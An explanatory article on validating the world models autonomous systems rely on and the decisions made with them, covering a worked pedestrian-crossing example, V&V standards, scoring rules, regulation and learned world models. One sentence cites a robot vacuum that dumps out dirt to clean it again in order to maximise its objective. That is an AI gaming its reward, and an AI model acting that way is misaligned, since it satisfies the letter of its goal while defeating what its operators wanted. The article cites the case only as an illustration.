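# Validating the model an autonomous system relies on, and validating its decisions given that model

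## What are the two questions, and where do they come from?

An autonomous system chooses its own actions with little or no human intervention. Driverless cars are the familiar example, but spacecraft, underwater vehicles and trading programs can qualify too. People tell such a system what to achieve and leave it to work out how. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classes a robot in an assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous. The robot may run without anyone's help, but the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict all of its behavior, including its decisions. Even quite a simple machine counts as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex environment, because the definition does not require intelligence.

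To make those decisions, the system needs a system model, which is a description of its surroundings that it can use to predict what will happen. Anyone deciding whether to trust the system must therefore find out whether the system model is good enough for its use and whether the system makes good decisions with it. Model validation means gathering evidence that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. Decision validation means gathering evidence that the choices a system makes with a model are acceptable in the world.

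The words "for a stated use" matter because no model is accurate about everything. A model's context of use is the question it should answer and the conditions under which people may rely on it. A street map that works well for planning a route doesn't help predict whether someone will step off the curb.

### One decision, from observation to result

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the edge of an unmarked crossing. The raw signals from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) make up the observation. The software uses them to form a belief, which in this field means the probabilities a system assigns to states of the world it cannot observe directly. For example, no sensor can detect whether the pedestrian intends to cross, so the software can only assign a probability to it, perhaps based on where she stands and which way she faces.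 The software then uses the belief to forecast what will follow from each action the car could take. The car brakes or drives on, and the result may be a collision, a needless stop or nothing at all.

Model validation applies to the belief and the forecast, since both describe the world and can be wrong about it. Decision validation starts from the forecast and covers the rule that turns it into an action, the downsides that the rule weighs, and what then happens on the road. Real systems often have longer chains. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, also includes mission goals and priorities, and changes that a system may make to its own logic as it learns in the field. Its analysts conclude that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision context that an autonomous system could face.

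A fault can occur at one point in the chain, as in a fatal accident on March 18, 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian in Arizona. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) recounts the crash from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, it then classified her as "other", then "vehicle", alternated between the two for about a second, and ended with "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never worked out her path. The car had detected her, but its belief about what she was and its forecast of where she would go failed. A cautious rule that slowed the car for any object it could not identify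 might still have saved her, so a bad model cannot always be separated from a bad decision as clearly as the chain suggests.

### The crossing in numbers

Suppose braking has a penalty of 5 units, for the delay and the jolt, and a collision has a penalty of 1,000. For simplicity, we assume that braking always prevents a collision, and that driving on always causes one if the pedestrian steps out. If she steps out with probability p, driving on has an average penalty of 1,000 × p, compared with 5 for braking, so braking is the right choice whenever p exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.005.

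The true value of p is 0.006. Over a thousand such encounters, a car that always brakes incurs 5,000 units of cost, while one that never brakes incurs 6,000 and hits six people. Braking is right by a thin margin, even though the pedestrian would have stayed where she was in 994 of the thousand cases.

The car does not have access to the true p. Its system model supplies an estimate, p̂, and the car brakes when p̂ exceeds 0.005.

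Engineers usually write problems of this sort as Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical form for choices with uncertain results. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| s | a state of the world | car approaching, pedestrian at the edge |
| a | an action | brake, or drive on |
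| T(s, a, s′) | transition probability: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ | 0.006 for a collision after driving on, 0 after braking |
| R(s, a, s′) | reward for that step, with costs as negative numbers | −5 for braking, −1,000 for a collision, otherwise 0 |
| γ | discount factor, from 0 to 1, which gives later rewards less weight | no effect, since there is only one decision |
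| π | policy: the rule that maps what a system believes to what it does | brake if p̂ exceeds 0.005 |
| V(π, s) | value: the average total reward from following π, starting in s | −5 if the policy brakes, −6 if it drives on |

Over a sequence of decisions, the value is the average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor, R₀ is the reward at the first step, and R₁ is the reward at the next. When the system cannot see the state s, the policy maps a belief b to an action instead, where b gives a probability to each possible state. A system's objective is the measure of cost or benefit it uses to rank its options. Here the rewards and the discount factor define the objective.

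Model validation compares T̂, the transition probabilities in the car's model, with T, the real ones, and checks whether the belief b can be trusted. Decision validation assesses the value the policy achieves under the real T. It must also check whether R weighs outcomes as the people affected would, because somebody chose to count a collision as 200 hard stops, and the mathematics does not determine that figure.

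### Verification, validation and the two kinds of model

Verification is checking that a system meets a written specification, whether or not the specification is the right one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, summarize it as "Did I build the system right?" and distinguish it from validity, "Did I build the right system?" They point out that a proof about an AI agent is always conditional. It shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behavior satisfies requirements ψ.

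An agent with a flawless proof can therefore still fail in practice. It may fail because φ is false, for example if the engineers assumed that nobody would step out from behind a parked van and somebody does. It may also fail when φ holds but ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Russell and colleagues also allow for a mixture, in which meeting ψ does harm only because φ has failed. Model validation is meant to catch a false φ, and decision validation is meant to catch a bad ψ. More proof does not help with a bad ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

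*Trustworthy AI* (2020), a paper on extending formal proof to AI, writes the same conditional as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E the system M satisfies property P. (M here is the program or design under proof and is unrelated to the system model.) *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the description of E first among five challenges. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to name all the variables that E should contain, let alone all the ways they can behave. Human drivers and pedestrians account for much of the difficulty, because they are part of the environment and existing models of human behavior are limited. The usual precaution is to include more behavior in E than can really occur. The proof is then conservative, provided that E also includes everything that can occur.

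E is an example of a test model, the simulator or other description of the world that people use to check a system. It is easy to confuse with the system model, which runs in the car and produces p̂. In the crossing example, the test model is in the laboratory and contains simulated pedestrians, who step out at a rate the engineers set. Suppose they set it at 0.003. Driving on then costs 3 units on average and braking still costs 5, so a car that never brakes beats one that always does in every large batch of simulated tests. On a real road, the car that always brakes does better. The fault is only in the test model, so work on the car's own model would not reveal it.

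Both kinds of model need validation, and either may be a world model, which is learned from data and predicts what follows from an action. Engineers also use "model" to mean a design, and *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception* (Rushby, 2022) distinguishes this use. Designers have a prescriptive model, which specifies how the machine should be. Safety work needs a descriptive model of the world with the machine in it. If verification shows that the actual machine matches the design, engineers can combine the design with the description of the world to check safety, though the result is only as good as that description.

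### How the questions took shape

The two questions did not come from a single author. Control engineers faced the problem of validating the model fairly early. Rushby explains that in classical control, engineers use a model to design the controller, but the deployed controller contains no explicit model. This works as long as the world stays as the designers described it. But air pressure and temperature change as an aircraft climbs, so engineers let controllers adjust their own parameters in flight, and then had to ask how to validate a model that changes during operation. According to Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration's approach is to validate several models beforehand and switch between them.

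The split became more visible in spacecraft software. NASA's Remote Agent, which first ran on the Deep Space One probe on May 17, 1999, planned the spacecraft's activities and recovered from faults on board. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Pecheur) describes Remote Agent's design as a general reasoning engine joined to an application-specific model. With this design, a tester can ask whether the model is right and, separately, whether the engine reasons properly from it. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) called testing the whole system by running through scenarios very inefficient for autonomy software, because the range of possible situations becomes so large.

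Later work on diagnostic software, which infers from sensor readings what has gone wrong in a machine, followed the same division. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* that Nikora and colleagues examined ways to check the diagnostic model, the diagnostic engine and the two combined. Nikora's group found it harder to get test procedures and expected results for a faulty component, which is the case a diagnostic system is built to handle, than for one that works normally.

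Working in AI research, Russell and colleagues observed in 2015 that conventional software runs on a machine whose workings its designers know, whereas robots operate in environments that designers know only in part. They suggested that in such cases it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids having to model the real environment. This approach checks whether the system's decisions are right given its model and leaves the model's accuracy as a separate question.

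Jha and colleagues (2020) state both questions together most plainly. They divide the functions of an autonomous system into perception, which builds the model, and action, which uses it. The case for safety then depends on how good the model is and how safe the selected actions are, given that model. They say a model should count as good if any action that engineers can show to be safe using the model is also safe when the system carries it out in the real world. The model may still rule out actions that are safe in reality. For example, a model that shows a pedestrian behind every parked truck will rule out many harmless actions, but it meets this standard, and Jha and colleagues call such a model "safely approximate".

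They focus mostly on the model because they hold that a conventional runtime monitor (a separate check that raises an alarm or overrides an action during operation) can usually guard the actions. "Safe, given the model" is also a narrower standard than "acceptable in the world". A car that refused to move whenever anyone stood near a curb would easily meet the first standard. Rushby returned to the theme in 2022, arguing that engineers designing self-driving cars worry about machine learning in the lower levels of perception but don't validate the model that combines all this perception.

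Leahy and colleagues are less confident about either half. They wrote as a working group of the IEEE, the international engineering association, with members from industry, universities and government. They say that in many if not most cases an autonomous system must keep an abstraction of its environment to guide its decisions, and that it is not clear how to verify that the abstraction is correct. They say engineers also don't understand well how the abstraction affects the decisions. Even defining a correct decision is hard, they add, when the system has only a minimal picture of its surroundings. Testers would call this the lack of a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a given output or decision was correct.

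The working group deliberately limited itself to verification, but its list of needs goes beyond verification. It argues that when software relies on models, engineers must check the models as well as the code that uses them, and that established practices, such as measuring how much of the code a set of tests has exercised, have no counterpart for models yet. A workshop report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), still lists the gap between models, simulations and physical systems among the major obstacles to dependable use.

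### What developers reported doing

Evidence on everyday practice is thin. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues published an anonymous survey of practitioners in 2025, but collected the answers between April and June 2019. Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 could continue because they had worked on autonomous systems or with model-based software engineering, a way of building software from formal diagrams and models. About 40 percent of those who named an industry worked in space. Of the 97 who answered a question about the consequences of failure, 45 percent said a failure would be catastrophic or hazardous.

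Most respondents had dropped out before the questions about checking, and only 37 said how they verified and validated their models. Testing was the most common method at 30 percent, followed by simulation at 24, manual inspection at 20 and automated analysis at 10, while 6 percent reported no checks. Respondents could select several methods, yet these figures add up to 90 percent, so they may well be shares of all selections rather than of respondents.

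On the decision side, 32 people said whether they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions of their system. About 18 of them (56 percent) had, 22 percent had not, and 22 percent marked the question as not applicable. Among the 34 who described their methods, simulation-based testing, unit and integration testing, and manual review were about equally common, at 18 to 20 percent each. A few wrote in other methods, such as comparing the system's performance with a human's. For checks during operation, the most common choice was monitoring whether variables stayed within their expected ranges, at 29 percent, compared with 16 percent for cross-checking that commanded actions had their intended effect.

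These numbers are too small to support many conclusions about the industry. The questionnaire was also about model-based software engineering, so most respondents probably took "models" to mean the diagrams from which they generate code, not the picture of the world that a system consults when it acts. The systems were also of an older kind. Rule-based methods accounted for 35 percent of the autonomous components that respondents described and machine learning for only 12 percent, which surprised the researchers even then. They are now repeating the survey to find out how practice has changed.

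## How is a model tested against the world before it is relied on?

When that survey asked practitioners how they validated their models, the most common answer was testing, which can mean anything from a glance at the output to years of measurement. Engineers who validate simulators follow a more definite procedure. They state the context of use, collect data not used to build the model, choose a measure of disagreement, set a tolerance, and report where they did not test the model. This procedure works for both system models and test models, though most written standards concern test models.

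### The procedure

For the car at the unmarked crossing, the context of use should be narrow enough to test. For example, a test could check whether the model correctly predicts if the chance that a waiting pedestrian steps out is above or below 0.005, at unmarked crossings in one city, in daylight, when the car approaches at 30 to 50 km/h. Whether the model "predicts pedestrians well" is too vague to test. Relying on the model at night or in snow requires evidence from those conditions.

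Before engineers compare a simulator with the world, they check that it solves its equations correctly. For this step, UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, recommends that developers look for faults in the code, estimate numerical errors such as rounding, and change the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most. Developers use this last check, called sensitivity analysis, to learn which inputs they must measure most carefully.

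The comparison needs fresh data because tuning (adjusting a model's parameters until it fits) can hide faults. A model with enough adjustable parameters will match the recordings used to tune it, even if it is wrong about why people step into the road. Holding back whole crossings or whole months is safer than splitting the recordings at random. Video frames of the same pedestrian look much alike, so if five out of ten went into the tuning, the other five are hardly new.

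Testers should set the tolerance before they see the results, since people who have already seen an error can usually find a reason to accept it. The tolerance should also depend on how the estimate will be used. If the true p is 0.006, the car brakes when the estimate is 0.0051 but drives on when it is 0.0049. If the true p were 0.2, an estimate of 0.1 would be a far larger error but would do no harm, because the car would brake anyway. Regulation 171 leaves the tolerance to the manufacturer, who should justify why it is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

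Reporting where a model is untested matters, as a case in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report shows. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, engineers estimated the damage with a program named Crater, which its developers had tuned on debris hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, but they had no evidence that it would also do so for debris of that size. The foam had broken a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, a part that Crater did not model. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

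### Measures of disagreement

When the model predicts a single measurable quantity, engineers can use the method in ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually known as V&V 20. ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The method starts from the comparison error:

E = S − D

S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Neither is exact, so engineers combine the uncertainties into one figure:

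u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Here u_num is the uncertainty from numerical approximation, u_input is the uncertainty from inexactly known inputs, and u_D is the uncertainty from the measurement. The model's own error probably lies within about 2 × u_val of E.

Suppose a simulator predicts that the car will stop in 20.0 meters, and on the test track it takes 21.5. E is −1.5 meters. With uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 meters, u_val is 0.59, so the simulator's stopping distances are probably between 0.3 and 2.7 meters too short. If the engineers had measured the distance carelessly, with an uncertainty of 1.5 meters instead of 0.3, the range would run from 4.7 meters too short to 1.7 meters too long. That range includes zero, so the simulator would appear consistent with the test, but only because the measurement was too imprecise to show the error.

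For this reason, |E| < u_val does not by itself show that a model is acceptable. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) explains that the standard's procedure estimates the model's error but does not determine whether that error is acceptable. The estimate applies only to the chosen quantity at the chosen test point. A supplement, VVUQ 20.1, combines comparisons at several places, times or quantities into an overall measure and accounts for uncertainties that the comparisons share.

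Many predictions are distributions and not single values. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008) proposed measuring the area between two curves for these. One curve, F(x), gives the share of the model's predictions at or below each value x, and the other, Sₙ(x), gives the same share for n observations:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

The area has the same units as the quantity being predicted. If the model predicts exactly 20 meters every time and four stops take 19, 20, 22 and 23 meters, the area is (1 + 0 + 2 + 3)/4, or 1.5 meters. The area also detects when a model has the right average but the wrong spread, which a comparison of averages would miss. To pool results from different conditions, such as wet and dry roads, Ferson and colleagues first calculate the fraction of the model's predictions that fall below each observation. If the model is right, these fractions are spread evenly between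 0 and 1.

The forecast at the crossing is a probability, and one pedestrian can't confirm or refute it, since she either steps out or stays put. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together. The Brier score is the average of (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the predicted probability that the pedestrian steps out, and y is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

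A proper score may barely register an error that changes the decision. For example, a pedestrian model might always give a probability of p̂ = 0.003 when the true probability is p = 0.006, so that the car drives on when it should brake. The model's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p̂ − p)², or 0.005964 + 0.000009, so the error worsens the score by only about 0.15 percent. The same error worsens the expected logarithmic score by about 3 percent, which is still easy to miss in a modest sample. A team that chose its pedestrian model by Brier score alone could well choose the wrong one.

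Calibration is a more direct check. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.006, the event happens in 0.6 percent. But a model can be calibrated without telling cases apart. Suppose half the pedestrians are waiting for a bus and step out with probability 0.001, while the other half want to cross and step out with probability 0.011. A model that gives everyone 0.006 is perfectly calibrated, and the car brakes for everyone, with a loss of 5 units each time. A model that distinguishes the two groups is also calibrated, and the car brakes only for those who want to cross. The average loss falls to 3 units, because it is still 5 for those who want to cross but only 1 for those waiting for a bus. Validation reports therefore need a measure of how well the model separates cases as well as a calibration figure.

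### Treating the model's error as part of the model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed that modelers should estimate a simulator's error alongside its parameters. They wrote each observation z as

z = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the simulator's output, x the known conditions, θ the parameters that need tuning, ρ a scaling factor and ε measurement noise. The new element was δ(x), the model discrepancy, which is the amount by which the scaled simulator would still be wrong under conditions x even with the best possible parameters. They represented δ as a Gaussian process, a statistical description of an unknown smooth curve in which similar conditions produce similar errors. The data then narrow down θ and δ together, and the modeler gets a corrected prediction with an honest range around it. They applied the method to a simulator of how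 radioactive material spread after an accident at the Tomsk-7 plant in Siberia.

Without δ, tuning makes the parameters compensate for whatever the simulator leaves out. For example, a braking simulator may include a parameter for tire grip but leave out how brakes weaken as they heat up. If engineers tune it on stops from 60 km/h, the grip parameter will end up somewhat too low to compensate. The simulator will fit those stops well but predict stops from 110 km/h poorly, because heat matters much more at that speed.

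Adding the discrepancy δ doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same data can often support either explanation. Low grip with no discrepancy may fit as well as normal grip with a large one. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrated this with a simple machine whose simulator ignored friction losses. When they left out the discrepancy, more data made them increasingly certain of a wrong parameter value. Including a vague discrepancy reduced the overconfidence but did not reliably recover the true value. For that they needed prior knowledge of the discrepancy's form, for instance that friction losses grow with effort. The correction is also least trustworthy outside the range of the data, where no observations constrain the smooth curve fitted to past errors.

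### Model invalidation

Control engineers often lack probabilities for disturbances and work with limits instead. A typical model of this kind is

y = (P + Δ)u + d

where u is the command, y the measured response, P the nominal model, Δ the permitted error in that model and d the permitted disturbance. Given a recording of u and y, the engineers look for any Δ and d within their limits that would make the equation hold. If there are none, the data have invalidated the model. Smith and Doyle (1992) developed this test for robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst permitted case. Poolla and colleagues (1994) then set it up for recordings over time, as an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently in many cases.

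Suppose that in the model of the car's brakes, hard braking reduces speed by 6 meters per second each second, give or take 0.5, and each speed reading is accurate to within 0.1 meters per second. During one second of hard braking, the reading falls from 20.0 to 15.2, a drop of 4.8. Given the possible errors in the two readings, the real drop could be as much as 5.0, but the smallest drop the model allows is 5.5. No permitted disturbance can explain the recording, so the engineers must reject the model. A wet road might explain the weaker braking. If the reading had fallen by 5.4, the real drop could have been 5.6, and the recording would have been consistent with the model.

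This test can reject a model but cannot prove it correct, which is why the field speaks of invalidation. Engineers can make a rejected model pass by widening its limits, and a model that permitted everything would pass every test. If they allow the braking to vary by 1.5 instead of 0.5, the recording on the wet road fits. The wider model is harder to refute but less useful, because the car must always plan for weak brakes and start to slow down much earlier.

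### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued more generally that nobody can verify a model of an open system, in the sense of showing it to be true. An open system is one with influences that the modeler can't fully know or measure. They had in mind models such as those that predict how groundwater might carry radioactive waste over thousands of years.

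Oreskes and colleagues had two main reasons. First, a match between predictions and observations doesn't prove a model true, because a false model may make the same predictions, for example when two errors cancel out. Second, when the data are incomplete, more than one model will usually fit them. Both pedestrian models above, the one that gives everyone 0.006 and the one that separates the two groups, agree with a count of how many people stepped out overall. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only confirm a model by degrees, never completely. They also objected to the word "validated", because the agencies responsible for nuclear waste had used it to suggest that a model reflects how the real world behaves.

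The usual reply is that validation was never meant to show that a model is true. In 1979, a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation had already defined it as showing that a model, within its domain, has "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application". Rykiel (1996) defended this definition for ecology.

This reply answers the charge that modelers claim too much, and it seems right about what validation means. But Oreskes and colleagues seem right about how people understand the word, and the difficulty they identified remains. "Fit for use" is a claim about future occasions based on evidence from past ones. If a school opens next to the crossing, p may double even though the validation report contained no errors. The claim therefore assumes that future encounters will resemble the sampled ones, which no amount of sampling can establish. Engineers can,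 however, state this assumption openly and check during operation whether it still holds.

### How much evidence the crossing needs

Even when the future does resemble the past, the evidence can be expensive. Suppose engineers want to show that p at the crossing exceeds 0.005, when it is really 0.006. They accept a 5 percent chance of concluding this wrongly if p is only 0.005, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting it when p is 0.006. The standard formula gives the number of encounters they need:

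n = [(1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.842 × √(0.006 × 0.994)) / (0.006 − 0.005)]² ≈ 33,000

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Over 33,000 encounters, the engineers would expect 165 pedestrians to step out if p is 0.005 and 198 if it is 0.006. They would conclude that p exceeds 0.005 if they counted about 187 or more.

A roadside camera can collect these data without anyone being hit, by counting the people who step out. At 200 encounters a day, one camera would need about five and a half months. That assumes the encounters are independent, which they are not at a single crossing, because the same commuters return every morning. If each person appears 50 times and the encounters of one person have a correlation of 0.02, the required number roughly doubles, to 65,000. People may also behave differently in front of a driverless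 car than in front of a human driver, in which case the camera's estimate of p would be wrong for the driverless car.

The number needed depends heavily on how close the truth lies to the threshold.

| True p | Independent encounters needed | Extra cost of never braking, per thousand encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0055 | 127,000 | 500 units |
| 0.006 | 33,000 | 1,000 units |
| 0.007 | 8,700 | 2,000 units |
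| 0.010 | 1,600 | 5,000 units |

The cases that need the most data are also the ones where a wrong choice matters least, judged by the penalties someone chose for the car. An engineer who can't collect data on 127,000 encounters may reasonably decide to have the car brake whenever the estimate is near 0.005. The car will then make some needless stops, but the study can be much smaller.

The result of a test also depends on whether engineers start by assuming that the model is right or that it is wrong. In a conventional test, they assume that it is right and reject it only if the data contradict it strongly. Suppose the car's model gives a probability of 0.003 that a person steps out, and engineers watch 500 encounters in which three people do. The observed rate is 0.006, double the prediction, but if the true rate were 0.003, three or more people would still step out in about 19 percent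 of such studies. The test doesn't reject the model, and the car goes on making the wrong decision. Because a small study is less likely to reject a wrong model, a developer has little reason to pay for a large one. In *Model Validation Using Equivalence Tests*, Robinson and Froese (2004) argued for assuming instead that the model is wrong by more than the tolerance, and accepting it only if the data show otherwise. Under that rule, 500 encounters would be far too few to approve the model.

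### How official frameworks tie evidence to the stakes

Regulators and standards bodies generally ask for more evidence when more depends on the model. Under ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, the evidence should be in proportion to how far a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences would be if that decision were wrong. ASME (2026) now lists the standard as VVUQ 40, together with a new worked example, VVUQ 40.1, on the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that attaches to the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and the model identifies the worst-case size for a fatigue test. If the model picks the wrong size, the laboratory will test a stronger tray and the weakest one may reach patients untested.

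The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted similar reasoning in its final guidance of November 2023 on computer models in medical device submissions. A manufacturer states the question the model addresses, its context of use and its risk, and then justifies how much evidence it has gathered. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, like the simulated diabetic patients that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials for some insulin controllers. It excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it is of little use for learned simulators.

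NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It published the first full version in 2008 and revision B in 2024. Under the original version, analysts rate a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the model's history of use, and report the ratings to the decision-maker. A low rating does not rule out using the model, but reporting it makes a manager less likely to overlook a gap in testing, such as a lack of tests on large pieces of foam.

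Banks have the longest experience with models that feed directly into decisions. For fifteen years, US regulators set out their expectations for these models in a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, how rigorously a bank validates a model should depend on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much the bank's business depends on its output. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it and watch whether its role grows. Validating a more important model includes reviewing its design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it during use. The reviewers should be independent enough to be objective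 and have enough influence to get the model changed.

The regulators also say that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. They say that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are new and changing quickly. Instead, they ask banks to set their own suitable controls for these models, including AI agents, which need the least human involvement to make decisions.

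The rules for road vehicles focus on simulators because manufacturers use them to test far more situations than they could drive through. Regulation 171 includes an example table that combines the consequence of a decision with the simulator's influence on the driver-assistance system, much as V&V 40 does. Under the regulation, manufacturers compare virtual tests with physical ones, estimate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results, and add safety margins to match. They collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which an assessor may audit and check with tests. Nearly all of these provisions use "should", whereas the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles contains nearly the same provisions with "shall".

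Under UN Regulation 171, the manufacturer should choose enough validation scenarios to give confidence that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios that were not part of the validation. The EU text requires enough scenarios to ensure that it will. No finite set of tests can ensure this, which recalls the argument of Oreskes and colleagues. The UN wording is therefore more defensible, even though it is only a recommendation.

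Newer UN rules, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, cover vehicles that drive themselves entirely. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that the rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road.

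The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of treaty members object. A notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30 gives them six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. Guidance on how to interpret the regulation is unfinished and is scheduled for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

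Japan's representative said that these rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and its reporting from the road than on pass/fail criteria, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). This approach makes sense for systems whose situations nobody can list in advance, but it depends heavily on documents that manufacturers write about themselves. A proposal of June 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add to these documents a statement of each simulator's scope and limitations.

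*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes this dependence on self-reporting across five approaches to credibility, including the rules for virtual vehicle tests. Self-reporting is especially weak when a manufacturer buys a model from a supplier and can't check the supplier's claims. Banks have the same problem with vendors who keep their code and data secret, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to validate the products they buy.

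*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* also finds that all five approaches assess simulation models one at a time. A vehicle simulator, however, combines models of the road, the sensors, the brakes and other people. Even if each model is accurate enough alone, their errors may add up, or one model may give another inputs outside the range the second was tested on. Comparing the whole simulator with reality would reveal these problems, but the necessary measurements often don't exist early in a design, and companies may be unable to share the ones that do. Regulation 171 does list validation of the integrated system as an option, but manufacturers may validate the parts instead.

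## How is a learned world model validated?

A learned world model is usually a neural network trained on video, sensor logs or text. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal values, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. In a hand-written simulator, engineers can compare the value for tire grip with the real grip they measure, but a learned model has no such labeled value. For the most part, engineers can only compare the network's outputs with what happens in the world.

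A learned world model simulates more than a moment by taking each prediction as its next input. Errors can build up along the resulting sequence, called a rollout. A rollout can also look real but show the wrong response to an action. For example, a video model might be trained on human drivers who nearly always braked when someone stepped out at the unmarked crossing. It might then show the car stopping even when the policy under test drives on. Every frame would look convincing, but the test would wrongly credit the policy with stopping.

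Engineers test whether a learned world model's output is realistic, whether its predictions are accurate over one step and over many, whether it responds correctly to actions absent from its training data, and whether policies perform equally well in the simulator and in reality. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Realistic output

Sharp, steady images are a poor guide to whether a video model can stand in for physical robot tests, although they are the easiest thing to score. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models for this use and found that following the robot's actions over a long rollout mattered most, while short-term visual realism mattered less. Annotators scored rollouts from 0 to 3 against recordings of the real robot. A rollout with distorted objects but the right outcome got 2, while a clean, stable one with the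 wrong outcome got 1.

In a driving simulator, the other vehicles have to behave realistically too. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) describes a check that compares the accelerations, relative speeds and times to collision of 1,715 simulated vehicles with the distributions in real driving logs. This would expose traffic that brakes too gently overall. It could still miss traffic that brakes hard as often as real drivers do, but at the wrong moments.

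Researchers can also test a simulator's realism on the software that will use its images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a driving planner real camera frames and the simulator's versions of the same frames. The endpoints of the two four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 meters, and the planner made the same choice to go or stop on 99.0 percent of frames. This is good evidence that the rendering has little effect on the planner. But pedestrians at the curb appear in few frames, and the one percent of frames with different choices could be concentrated among them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model predicts the right future.

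### One step and many steps

A prediction that is accurate one step ahead may be useless thirty steps ahead. If each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the error after n steps is

eₙ = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply nε when L is 1. Suppose a model predicts a pedestrian's position ten times a second and adds an error of 1 centimeter each time. After three seconds, the error is about 10 centimeters if L is 0.9, 30 centimeters if L is 1, and 1.6 meters if L is 1.1. The last could put a person who is standing on the curb in the path of the car. All three models would look equally good in a one-step test.

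*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors compounded in a network that predicted planetary orbits. The network was given 50 positions and generated the next 50 from its own predictions. Its errors grew so quickly that the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of noise worked best.

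Models that predict in text have a similar weakness. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that models for computer-use agents identify the next screen state fairly reliably but are much weaker over a whole procedure. It also covers a test of physical tasks in which leading models performed near chance when reasoning several steps ahead, while people remained highly accurate. Validation reports should therefore give the error at the horizon the decision depends on, which is a few seconds at the crossing.

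### Actions missing from the data

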